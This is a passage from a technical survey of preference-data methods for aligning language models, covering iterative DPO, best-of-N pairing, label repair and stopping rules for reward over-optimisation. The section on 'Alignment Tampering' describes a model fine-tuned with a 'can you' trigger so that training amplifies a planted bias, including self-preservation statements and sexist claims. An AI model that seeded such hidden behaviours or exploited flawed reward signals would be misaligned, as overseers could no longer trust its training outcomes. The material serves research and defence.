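*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of its model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. As new batches of human comparisons arrived, Meta trained better reward models and then a new version of the policy. The first four versions used only rejection sampling, in which the model learns to imitate its own best-of-n answers. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated these answers, and the smaller models learned from the selected ones. For the fifth version, Meta added PPO after rejection sampling.

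*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of training that used DPO instead of PPO. In each round, annotators compared answers from two different models. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but ran DPO mainly on the most recent batches. This makes sense because a reward model benefits from varied answers, while DPO works best on answers close to the policy's own. For rejection sampling, the latest model usually wrote 10 to 30 answers per prompt.

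A smaller project can follow part of this practice without repeated rounds. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate DPO datasets for the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of open models.

### SPIN: rounds without a judge

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) describes SPIN, which makes preference pairs without a judge. It starts with the example answers from supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the current policy answers the same prompts, and SPIN marks each example as chosen and the policy's answer as rejected. The policy then trains on these pairs with a loss much like DPO's, and the new policy writes the rejected answers for the next round.

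Because the rejected answers are always newly sampled from the policy, training targets the ways the policy still differs from the examples. Once its answers are indistinguishable from the examples, it has nothing left to learn. SPIN therefore can't take a model beyond the quality of its examples, and it rejects the policy's answer even when that answer is better than the example.

In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well on a set of benchmarks after one round as a model trained with DPO on 62,000 new preference pairs. After the second round, it did better than the DPO model on most of them. The examples were UltraChat conversations generated by ChatGPT, so the model was learning to match a stronger model. A team with mediocre examples shouldn't expect the same gains.

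### How many answers to draw and which to pair

A team with a judge has to decide how many answers to draw for each prompt (*N*) and which two to pair. The chosen answer is usually the best one, and the rejected answer is either the worst or a random pick from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what a reward model learns from such pairs.

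If an answer is better than a fraction *F* of the policy's answers, and the rejected answer is an independent random draw, the learned reward is approximately

(*N* − 1) × log *F* + constant

If one answer beats 90% of the others and another beats 50%, the gap between their rewards is 0.59 when *N* is 2 and 4.1 when *N* is 8. The predicted probability that the better answer is preferred therefore rises from 64% to 98%. A larger gap is easier to learn from few pairs because small errors in the scores are less likely to reverse the order.

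The drawback of a large *N* is that the dataset contains fewer kinds of comparison. The best of two answers comes from the bottom half of the policy's range 25% of the time, but the best of eight does so only 0.4% of the time, so the reward model is rarely trained on comparisons between two mediocre answers. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a team should use a large *N* when labels are scarce and a small *N* when they are plentiful.

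They tested this with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating an existing reward model's judgments as correct. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2. The larger *N* needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated answers. Pairing the best answer with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, but made little difference when there were many. In a synthetic test with more than 100,000 pairs, drawing two answers beat drawing eight by up to 10 points, but this reversal did not appear with real text.

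The saving in labels can disappear if people have to compare answers to find the best one. Pukdee and colleagues count log₂ *N* comparisons per prompt, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The full tournament takes *N* − 1 comparisons, or 15 for 16 answers. The 2,048 pairs would then require 30,720 comparisons, more than the 8,192 needed when *N* is 2. A large *N* makes sense when an annotator can spot the best answer quickly, as with images, or when an automatic judge narrows down the candidates first.

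If a reward model is meant to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, the policy that supplies its training answers should produce plenty that fall between the two. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring answers to the pool improved the reward model's accuracy, and adding more high-scoring ones clearly lowered it. A policy that has already become safe may therefore be a poor source of new safety data. All these tests measured reward model accuracy, and none involved training a policy with the reward model.

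A team can also use the model's early answers to guide later ones. In *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*, Ye and Ng (2024) have the model write half of its answers independently, pick the best one with a reward model, and ask the model to improve on it for the other half. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best of 16 answers sampled this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.0% for the best of 16 independent answers and 32.9% for the best of 32. Gains on Arena-Hard were mostly smaller. Because the improved answers all start from one draft, they may be less varied than independent ones.

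### Preference distillation instead of rounds

Preference distillation is meant to provide the benefit of repeated rounds without generating new answers. DP3O, described earlier, uses a reward model's soft labels to do this and closed about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO.

In the same experiment, iterative DPO needed all three of its rounds to overtake ordinary DPO. After one round, the policy beat its starting model only 53% of the time. After two rounds it won 78% of the time, just short of the 79% for ordinary DPO on the fixed dataset. Each round used only a third of the prompts, which may explain the slow start. A team that stops after one small round could easily conclude, wrongly, that iterative DPO is worse than ordinary DPO.

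Zhang and colleagues found that every mixture they tried of soft and original labels beat the original labels alone. Soft labels from DPO's implicit reward model worked less well than those from an ordinary reward model. In their theory, soft labels reduce the noise in training but pass on the reward model's errors. Distillation can't improve coverage, because the answers stay the same. It takes little extra work for a team that already has suitable pairs, but it can't replace new answers when the policy has moved far from the old ones.

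### When the model's own habits enter the data

With on-policy data, unlike a fixed dataset from another source, the model in training writes both answers in every pair and so influences what the judge can choose between. If its better answers also tend to contain an unwanted feature, the judge will prefer them for their quality, and the labels will appear to favour the feature as well. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that training can then amplify the feature.

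To create this problem on purpose, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't, each about half the time. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

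In 41.2% of the pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without a mention of AI 79% of the time. A reward model trained on the pairs nevertheless favoured the answer with the mention in 77% of such matched cases.

Before training, 19% of the model's answers to a general set of prompts mentioned AI. After PPO or DPO, nearly all did. Best-of-n sampling with 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%. The judged quality of the answers rose at the same time, so a team watching only the win rate would have thought the run was successful. In further best-of-n tests, the same setup amplified sexist claims, statements about self-preservation and the promotion of brands such as Nike.

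Even a weak link between quality and the unwanted feature can make the feature more common. When answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than those that didn't, best-of-16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were equally good, the share didn't rise.

An unbiased judge doesn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models, and all of them scored answers without the mention higher when the content was similar. Best-of-n with these models still amplified the bias, because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained the mention. The pairs can also spread the bias to other models. After PPO with a reward model trained on the tampered pairs, a clean Qwen3-4B model mentioned AI in 21% of its answers, up from 10%.

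The researchers tested several defences:

| Defence | Effect on the bias | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models | Rose to 100% of answers | Win rate above 90% |
| InfoRM, which filters out irrelevant features | Rose to 59% | Win rate of only 64% |
| RRM, which augments the data to separate content from artefacts | Rose to 67% | Win rate of only 70% |
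| Retraining the reward model on new pairs, five times | Largely suppressed by the fifth time | Win rate rose more slowly |

Retraining worked because the optimised policies mentioned AI in almost every answer. Both answers in a new pair then contained the word, so the reward model no longer learned to favour it from these pairs. However, each cycle in this experiment restarted reinforcement learning from the original model. Iterative DPO usually continues from the latest policy. If that policy always mentions AI, none of its new answers will omit the word, so a judge cannot prefer one that does.

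Hahm and colleagues also looked for prompts for which the model's answers form two clusters, one with high rewards and one with low. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. The most common word pair in the flagged prompts was "can you". But the test's false-positive rate of 56% is too high for routine use.

It is unclear whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter, since the researchers created this one deliberately. But the mechanism doesn't require any intent from the model, and the length growth in Shen and colleagues' experiments may be a mild case that arose naturally. A team can check its own pairs, but only for features it thinks to count. For each feature, it can compare how often the feature appears only in the chosen answer with how often it appears only in the rejected one. If the counts are lopsided, the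 team can rewrite some good answers to remove the feature and see whether the judge still prefers them.

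## Correcting and filtering the dataset between rounds

Between rounds, a team can repair its existing preference pairs as well as collect new answers. It can drop a pair, flip it by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, relabel it with a better judge, or rewrite the prompt or an answer. Many public datasets need some repair. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open DPO datasets, found that for most kinds of task, a reward model scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one in a noticeable share of pairs.

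| Repair | Evidence that suggests it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | People can't decide between the answers, or good judges split | Loses information and may remove hard cases |
| Flip | Trusted judges clearly prefer the rejected answer | Makes a correct label wrong if the judges are mistaken |
| Relabel | A reward model contradicts the label or scores the answers almost equally | One more human or AI judgement per pair |
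| Rewrite | Both answers are poor, often because the prompt is unclear | Needs new answers and labels, and may change the task |

### How much a contradiction proves

A label that contradicts a reward model isn't necessarily wrong, because people often disagree about close pairs. Suppose 10% of a dataset's labels are reversed at random and the reward model's probabilities are accurate. If the model scores the rejected answer 1 point higher than the chosen one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the rejected answer a 73% chance of being preferred. The probability that the label is a reversed one is then

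0.1 × 0.73 / (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.27) = 23%

The probability that the label is wrong is 69% at a gap of 3 points and 94% at a gap of 5. It passes 50% at a gap of about 2.2, so flipping pairs with smaller gaps would create more errors than it fixed.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that one label per pair isn't enough to find every reversed label unless the gap between the two responses is very large. The required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 10,000 pairs it is a little over 9.2 points, which means the better response is preferred 99.99% of the time. Real datasets contain many close comparisons, so no algorithm can find all their reversed labels without more judgements.

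Their method, RW-DPO, therefore gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 if the label seems reliable, 0.5 if it carries no information and 0 if it seems reversed. Training alternates between updating the policy and lowering the weights of pairs that the policy strongly contradicts. When 10% to 30% of labels were deliberately flipped, RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as the share grew. It even beat ordinary DPO on the original labels, possibly because some of those were also wrong.

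In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) similarly sort pairs into clean, flipped and tied. For a tied pair, training discourages a large gap between the two answers. They argue that dropping suspicious pairs wastes information, since a flipped pair is useful once it is reversed. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. But the advantage over dropping pairs isn't always clear. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO won 56.75% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with DPO, while one trained with ROPO, which can discard pairs but not reverse them, won 56.5%.

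RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both assess labels using the policy's own implicit rewards, so errors in the policy can override correct labels. Both methods start with ordinary DPO to reduce this risk, but that helps only if most of the labels are correct.

### Skywork's two-stage repair

Skywork instead used human judgements to guide its corrections. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million to train a family of reward models. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs.

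The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models described each one, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain and how to judge it. People then verified some of the pairs and corrected the descriptions where necessary. These human-verified pairs guided eight rounds of the following cycle:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs labelled by AI judges.
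2. Test it on the human-verified pairs to find its errors and the choices it was unsure about.
3. Retrieve unverified pairs with similar conversations and descriptions.
4. Show each retrieved pair to several AI judges, along with similar human-labelled examples, and combine their verdicts.
5. Add the new AI and human labels to the dataset.

The number of pairs to retrieve depends on *p*, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. If *p* is 0.5 or less, the program retrieves 8 similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves

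8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up

If the model chooses correctly with 70% confidence, the result is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the program retrieves 3 pairs. At 95% confidence, it retrieves only 1. Most of the new labels therefore go to the kinds of comparison that are difficult for the reward model.

The second stage handled tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. A pair stayed if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its label. Otherwise, the AI judges decided, again with human-labelled examples in their prompts. Skywork also trained a "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs. To pass an additional check, a label had to agree with the gold model and with either the AI judges or the best first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed without needing further labels.

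To test the filters, people judged random samples of the pairs that each filter would keep or flip.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
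| Best first-stage model and gold model together | 86% | 92% |

If a team had used the older 8-billion-parameter model to flip labels, 43% of the flips would have been wrong. Requiring the two older models to agree hardly helped (71% and 60%), so agreement between models is good evidence only if at least one of them has learned from reliable labels.

### What Skywork's repairs achieved

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the seed model, which Skywork had trained on a small, carefully filtered dataset. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

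Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the process separately, but only for the first round. Filtering with AI judges alone raised the average score on reward model benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

A separate test compared ways of labelling by hand. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had the descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and before this labelling, reward models trained on these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. It is therefore uncertain whether adding the descriptions and guidelines helped, though the full protocol was fairly clearly better.

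Another comparison covered all eight rounds. "Flipped pairs" means pairs that the process had rejected, added back with their labels reversed.

| Training data | Seed stage | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
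| The same, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

Flipping added 4 points in the eighth round when people had guided the process. Without human guidance, it lowered the score in six of the eight rounds. This fits the agreement test, in which models grounded in human labels were much better at deciding what to flip.

Reward model benchmarks are an unreliable guide to reinforcement learning, so the results for trained policies matter more. Skywork trained Llama-3.1-8B with several reward models and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The policy scored 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 31.6 after training with an older Skywork reward model of similar size, and 40.9 with the new one. Qwen2.5-7B also did better with the new reward model (52.3 against 45.9). These tests support the finished dataset, but don't show how much each repair contributed to the policies' scores.

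The dataset took modest human labour for its size. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, these would have cost about $8,000 to $80,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so a team that had to hire everyone would spend more. For planning, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for an automatic check. At those prices, $50,000 could buy 50,000 human labels, 250,000 AI labels and 1.25 million checks.

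### Choosing pairs by score margin

A correctly labeled pair can still waste training time if the policy has already learned the preference it shows. Two common rules for selecting more useful pairs can conflict. One keeps pairs with a large gap between the reward model's scores, because the better answer is clear. The other keeps pairs with a small gap between the policy's implicit rewards, because the policy doesn't yet distinguish the answers. If both gaps are large, the first rule keeps the pair and the second drops it.

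Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two rules in a measure they call alignment potential:

alignment potential = size of the reward model's gap − size of the policy's gap

A pair with a reward model gap of 4 and a policy gap of 1 scores 3. If the policy gap grows to 3.5, the pair scores only 0.5, since the policy has little left to learn from it.

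The formula ignores the direction of each gap to limit damage from wrong labels. In one example from a public dataset, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, and the pair would look exceptionally useful. Subtracting their sizes gives 0.7, which is below the dataset's average of about 1.3. However, a pair with the same gap sizes would also score 0.7 if the reward model were right and the policy wrong. The formula therefore avoids some bad labels but also leaves some of the policy's worst mistakes uncorrected.

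In the main test, Huang and colleagues trained models on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential. Compared with a random 40%, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B-it. Selecting by alignment potential also did better than selecting by either gap alone.

The advantage was less consistent when the team generated new prompts and selected from the resulting pairs. With SimPO, adding 10,000 selected pairs brought Llama's win rate to 43.8%, compared with 35.8% for 10,000 more pairs built from ordinary prompts. With DPO, the figures were 42.8% and 42.7%. The method also requires tuning β, which scales the policy's gap. The ranking depends almost entirely on the reward model when β is very small, and on the policy when it is very large.

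### When weak answers are good enough

Alignment potential measures the difference between two answers, not the quality of either one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a difference can be enough to improve a model even when both answers are worse than the model's own.

"The Delta Learning Hypothesis" describes training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer answers from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model's answer always counted as better, so nobody judged individual pairs. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models to write and judge the answers, raised it to 63.0. Judging alone cost about $10,000 for that dataset. The Allen Institute for AI later used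 this method, called delta learning, for its Olmo 3 models.

A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 6 sections with bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with 3 sections reduced this to 4.4. But when it was trained with DPO to prefer answers with 3 sections to answers with 2, it wrote 81 sections on average, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it wrote about one. Imitation moves the model towards the chosen answer, while DPO moves it in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one, sometimes far past both. If the two answers come from weak models that share a mistake, the mistake appears in both and largely cancels out.

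The same experiment shows why the chosen and rejected answers need to differ in the intended way, since DPO will exaggerate an unwanted feature just as readily. Some mislabelled pairs do little harm if the labels favour the better answer on average. GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs with the rule that the larger model's answer is better, and training on its labels instead gave a similar average score.

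Geng and colleagues also tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, then levelled off. The chosen answers also had to be reasonably close to the policy's level. When they came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller than expected from the quality gap. When both answers came from models much stronger than the policy, with the 72-billion-parameter model's answer chosen over one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, training made the policy worse. The probabilities of both answers fell in these runs, so the policy may have been learning to avoid good behaviour.

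A filter that keeps only pairs with excellent chosen answers can discard useful data. It makes more sense to check that the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one and not much worse than what the policy can already write.

### Rewriting unclear prompts

Sometimes both answers are poor because the prompt is poor. One UltraFeedback prompt is "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" The model's two answers give different lengths, and relabelling the pair can't make either answer correct.

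*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) rewrites such prompts. The policy writes two answers, and a reward model scores them. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and safety, and rewrites it. The policy answers the new prompt, and the process repeats up to three times. Each refinement costs about $0.0026. The monkey prompt became a request for the typical length of needles used in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears.

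The table compares ways of treating the same 32,000 prompts before DPO on Llama-3-8B.

| Treatment | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9% |
| Dropping pairs with low rewards | 9.0% |
| Rewriting the answers | 11.8% |
| Rewriting the weak prompts | 18.8% |

Dropping pairs gave worse results than leaving the dataset unchanged, perhaps because fewer examples remained. Much of the gain from rewriting prompts comes from using a strong model as the rewriter. In a test that rewrote every prompt once, rewriting with GPT-4o reached 16.2% without the criteria and 19.5% with them. The gain from refinement was much smaller for Mistral-7B, which rose from 13.0% to 14.6%.

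Most of the improvement from repeated refinement came in the first few passes. Making the threshold stricter, which sends more prompts for rewriting, eventually hurt SimPO's results. When Lee and colleagues refined prompts during iterative training, length-adjusted win rates after three rounds were only 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than without refinement, and some other scores fell. Models trained with refinement did worse on some tasks with strict output formats.

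Rewriting a prompt can also change what a model learns from it. When people compared 60 prompts with their rewritten versions, 40 kept the same intent, 13 changed slightly and 5 became different tasks. In one of these 5, a question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew became an instruction to hold a knife safely. But real users ask confused questions, and a model needs training to point out the confusion, as InstructGPT's answer about eating socks showed. A team should keep some unclear prompts and pair a poor guess at the user's meaning with an answer that asks for clarification.

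### When filtering removes the cases that matter

Filtering labels by agreement with the reward model can turn a majority preference into a unanimous one. Suppose 80% of people prefer brief answers to a certain kind of question and 20% prefer detailed ones. An accurate reward model scores the brief answer 1.39 points higher, which corresponds to an 80% preference. If the team drops every label that contradicts the model, all the remaining labels favour brief answers, and the next reward model will learn a much larger gap. Flipping those labels instead has the same effect. If the team filters the test set too, measured accuracy can rise from 80% to 100% even though the model now represents people's preferences less accurately.

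An agreement filter can remove evidence of a reward model's bias as well as differences in taste. A reward model biased towards length disagrees with people mostly on pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, so the filter removes the best evidence of that bias. *RLTHF* notes that the examples that are difficult for a judge are often the most important for adapting a model to a specialised task.

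Skywork's gold model reduces this risk for errors that its annotators caught. But the annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not capture minority preferences. Most of the benchmarks they used wouldn't show whether it does, because they test whether a model picks one accepted answer.

Some projects do the opposite and keep the examples that produce disagreement. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for learning a minority group's preferences that discards the group's labels that a general reward model already agrees with and trains on the rest, usually a third to a half of the data. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps prompts about images on which several models disagree, since such prompts tend to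 be complex or ambiguous. These filters also concentrate any labelling errors, so they need more careful checking than an agreement filter does.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different people's preferences is neutral. A team that has to train one model for everyone can at least find out whose preferences its filter overrules. Before changing any labels, it can have people judge 200 random pairs where the filter contradicts the original label, without showing them that label. If they agree with the filter 57% of the time, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from chance and the pairs need relabelling. If they agree 92% of the time, flipping the labels is reasonable for most of the data. The team should still check the results by topic, language and annotator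 group, and keep the original labels so that it can undo the changes in a later round.

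## Deciding when to stop

Better data can delay over-optimisation but not rule it out, because training still pushes up a score that only approximates what people want. A team therefore needs a way to tell when further training has stopped helping. It must decide whether to stop within a training run, between rounds and, if the model revises its own answers, within each revision loop.

### How true quality rises and then falls

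The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so the paper used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao et al. trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

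The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, even as the small model's score continued to climb. Two formulas describe the gold score well:

best-of-n: true quality = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: true quality = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and quality is the gain over that policy. *a* reflects how fast quality rises at first, and *b* reflects how strongly the scorer's errors reduce the gain. Both differ between scorers, and a team has to estimate them from its own measurements.

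The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *a* / (2*b*). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of answers drawn:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

A divergence of 4 nats therefore corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Drawing more than that would make the chosen answers worse on average. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers per prompt, which is more than anyone would draw.

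The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, this gives *d* = 2.72 and a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. The curve is rather flat near its peak. Quality stays within 10% of the maximum between 4 and 16 nats, so stopping a little early or late loses little quality. The flatness also makes the peak hard to find with a noisy evaluation.

Gao and colleagues found the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The two methods need separate KL limits, because reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement.

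Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better. Choosing higher-scoring answers would bring less improvement than the scores suggest, but it would never lower average quality.

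Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. This suggests that a team might be able to find its stopping point on a small model first, though the experiment covered only two policy sizes.

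The gold model is a convenient stand-in for people, but unlike theirs, its scores are never inconsistent or inflated by well-written mistakes. Human labels can differ from what people want, and this setup can't measure the over-optimisation that results.

### The same curve in direct preference training

DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

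For DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a best-of-n type of curve fitted them about as well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest. IPO held up better than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

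With a small β, which restrains the policy only loosely, the model often performed best after training on just a quarter of the dataset. A team that always trains for one full pass and saves only the final model would miss that checkpoint.

The usual training statistics, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit rewards, were only weakly related to win rate among models of the same size, so they could not be used to predict when it would get worse. The probability of the chosen answers, which DPO often lowers, was more informative. But a fall in this probability is not by itself a reason to stop, because win rates improved as it began to fall and got worse only after it had fallen further.

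### Setting a limit in advance

The simplest rules set the stopping point before the run begins. A team can stop after a fixed number of steps, which requires no measurements, or when the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model reaches a limit, which requires the probabilities of new answers under both.

A KL limit at least responds to how fast a particular policy is changing. But KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is an improvement. A harmless habit of phrasing can be enough to reach the limit, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. A limit that worked for one reward model may also be much too loose for a weaker one.

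Training with a KL penalty still needs a limit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier. It raised the policy's score from the small reward model at a given divergence but didn't improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

More preference data justifies a higher limit, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule for how the achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons *M* and the KL limit *K*:

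achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

If the limit *K* is well below log *M*, the policy leaves some of the information in its data unused, but raising *K* well above log *M* brings no further gain. The limit should therefore grow with log *M*, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising it by about 2.3 nats. The theory doesn't give a starting value, because that depends on how much a comparison on one prompt reveals about answers to other prompts.

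To test how the gain depends on the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on *M* of its comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best gain each model could achieve grew closely in line with the square root of log *M*. This fitted much better than *M* or its square root, though log *M* fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and used no human labels, so it is not yet known whether the rule holds for ordinary training.

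The theory also predicts that quality levels off past the limit rather than falling, because it assumes a scorer that makes the best possible use of its data. A real reward model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, in which case going past the limit lowers quality.

### Watching a held-out evaluation

A team can instead evaluate saved checkpoints during training on prompts kept out of the training data, with a judge that isn't used to compute the reward. If the score falls several times in a row, the team stops the run and keeps the best earlier checkpoint. Training past that checkpoint wastes some computation but doesn't make the final model worse, as long as the evaluation picks the right checkpoint.

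*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared such a rule with simpler ones in a simulation of a shared computing platform. The simulation involved no language model, and the researchers constructed the training curves so that 60% of the RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the rest kept improving. Each workload had 200 jobs, about 80% of them RLHF and the rest other kinds of fine-tuning. The simulation evaluated the RLHF runs every 15% of the way through.

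| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two consecutive falls | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at a fixed point (50% or 65% of the run) | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Precision is the share of stopped runs that were over-optimising, and recall is the share of over-optimising runs that the rule stopped. The false-alarm figures make all three rules look better than they are, because they are calculated over every job that wasn't over-optimising, including other kinds of fine-tuning. The fixed rule stopped every RLHF run, so its false-alarm rate among RLHF runs that weren't over-optimising was 100%. The two-fall rule's rate among those runs was probably about 2%.

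The simulation also favoured the two-fall rule to some extent. Its loss levels off at about the same time in good and bad runs, so a rule based on loss can't distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO results suggest this assumption is fair. The simulated evaluation curves are more doubtful, because every bad run has a clear peak followed by a steady drop, while scores in real runs can hover for a long time.

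Noise weakened the two-fall rule gradually. When the evaluation's random error had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with a post-peak drop of 0.10 to 0.30, the rule's precision was 91% and its recall 89%. At a standard deviation of 0.12, precision was 81% and recall 70%. Waiting for four falls in a row almost never stopped a run, because too few evaluations remained after the peak. The two-fall rule saved 24% of the planned computation with an evaluation every 5% of the run, 10% at the default interval and under 1% with an evaluation every 30%.

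Two consecutive falls in evaluation score are weak evidence of decline, because they are common even when quality has stopped changing. If each evaluation has an independent random error, any three successive scores on a plateau have a one in six chance of coming in falling order, and ten evaluations have a 77% chance of including two consecutive falls. Stopping on a plateau does no harm, but scores from a slowly improving policy can look much the same, so stopping after two falls could end training too early.

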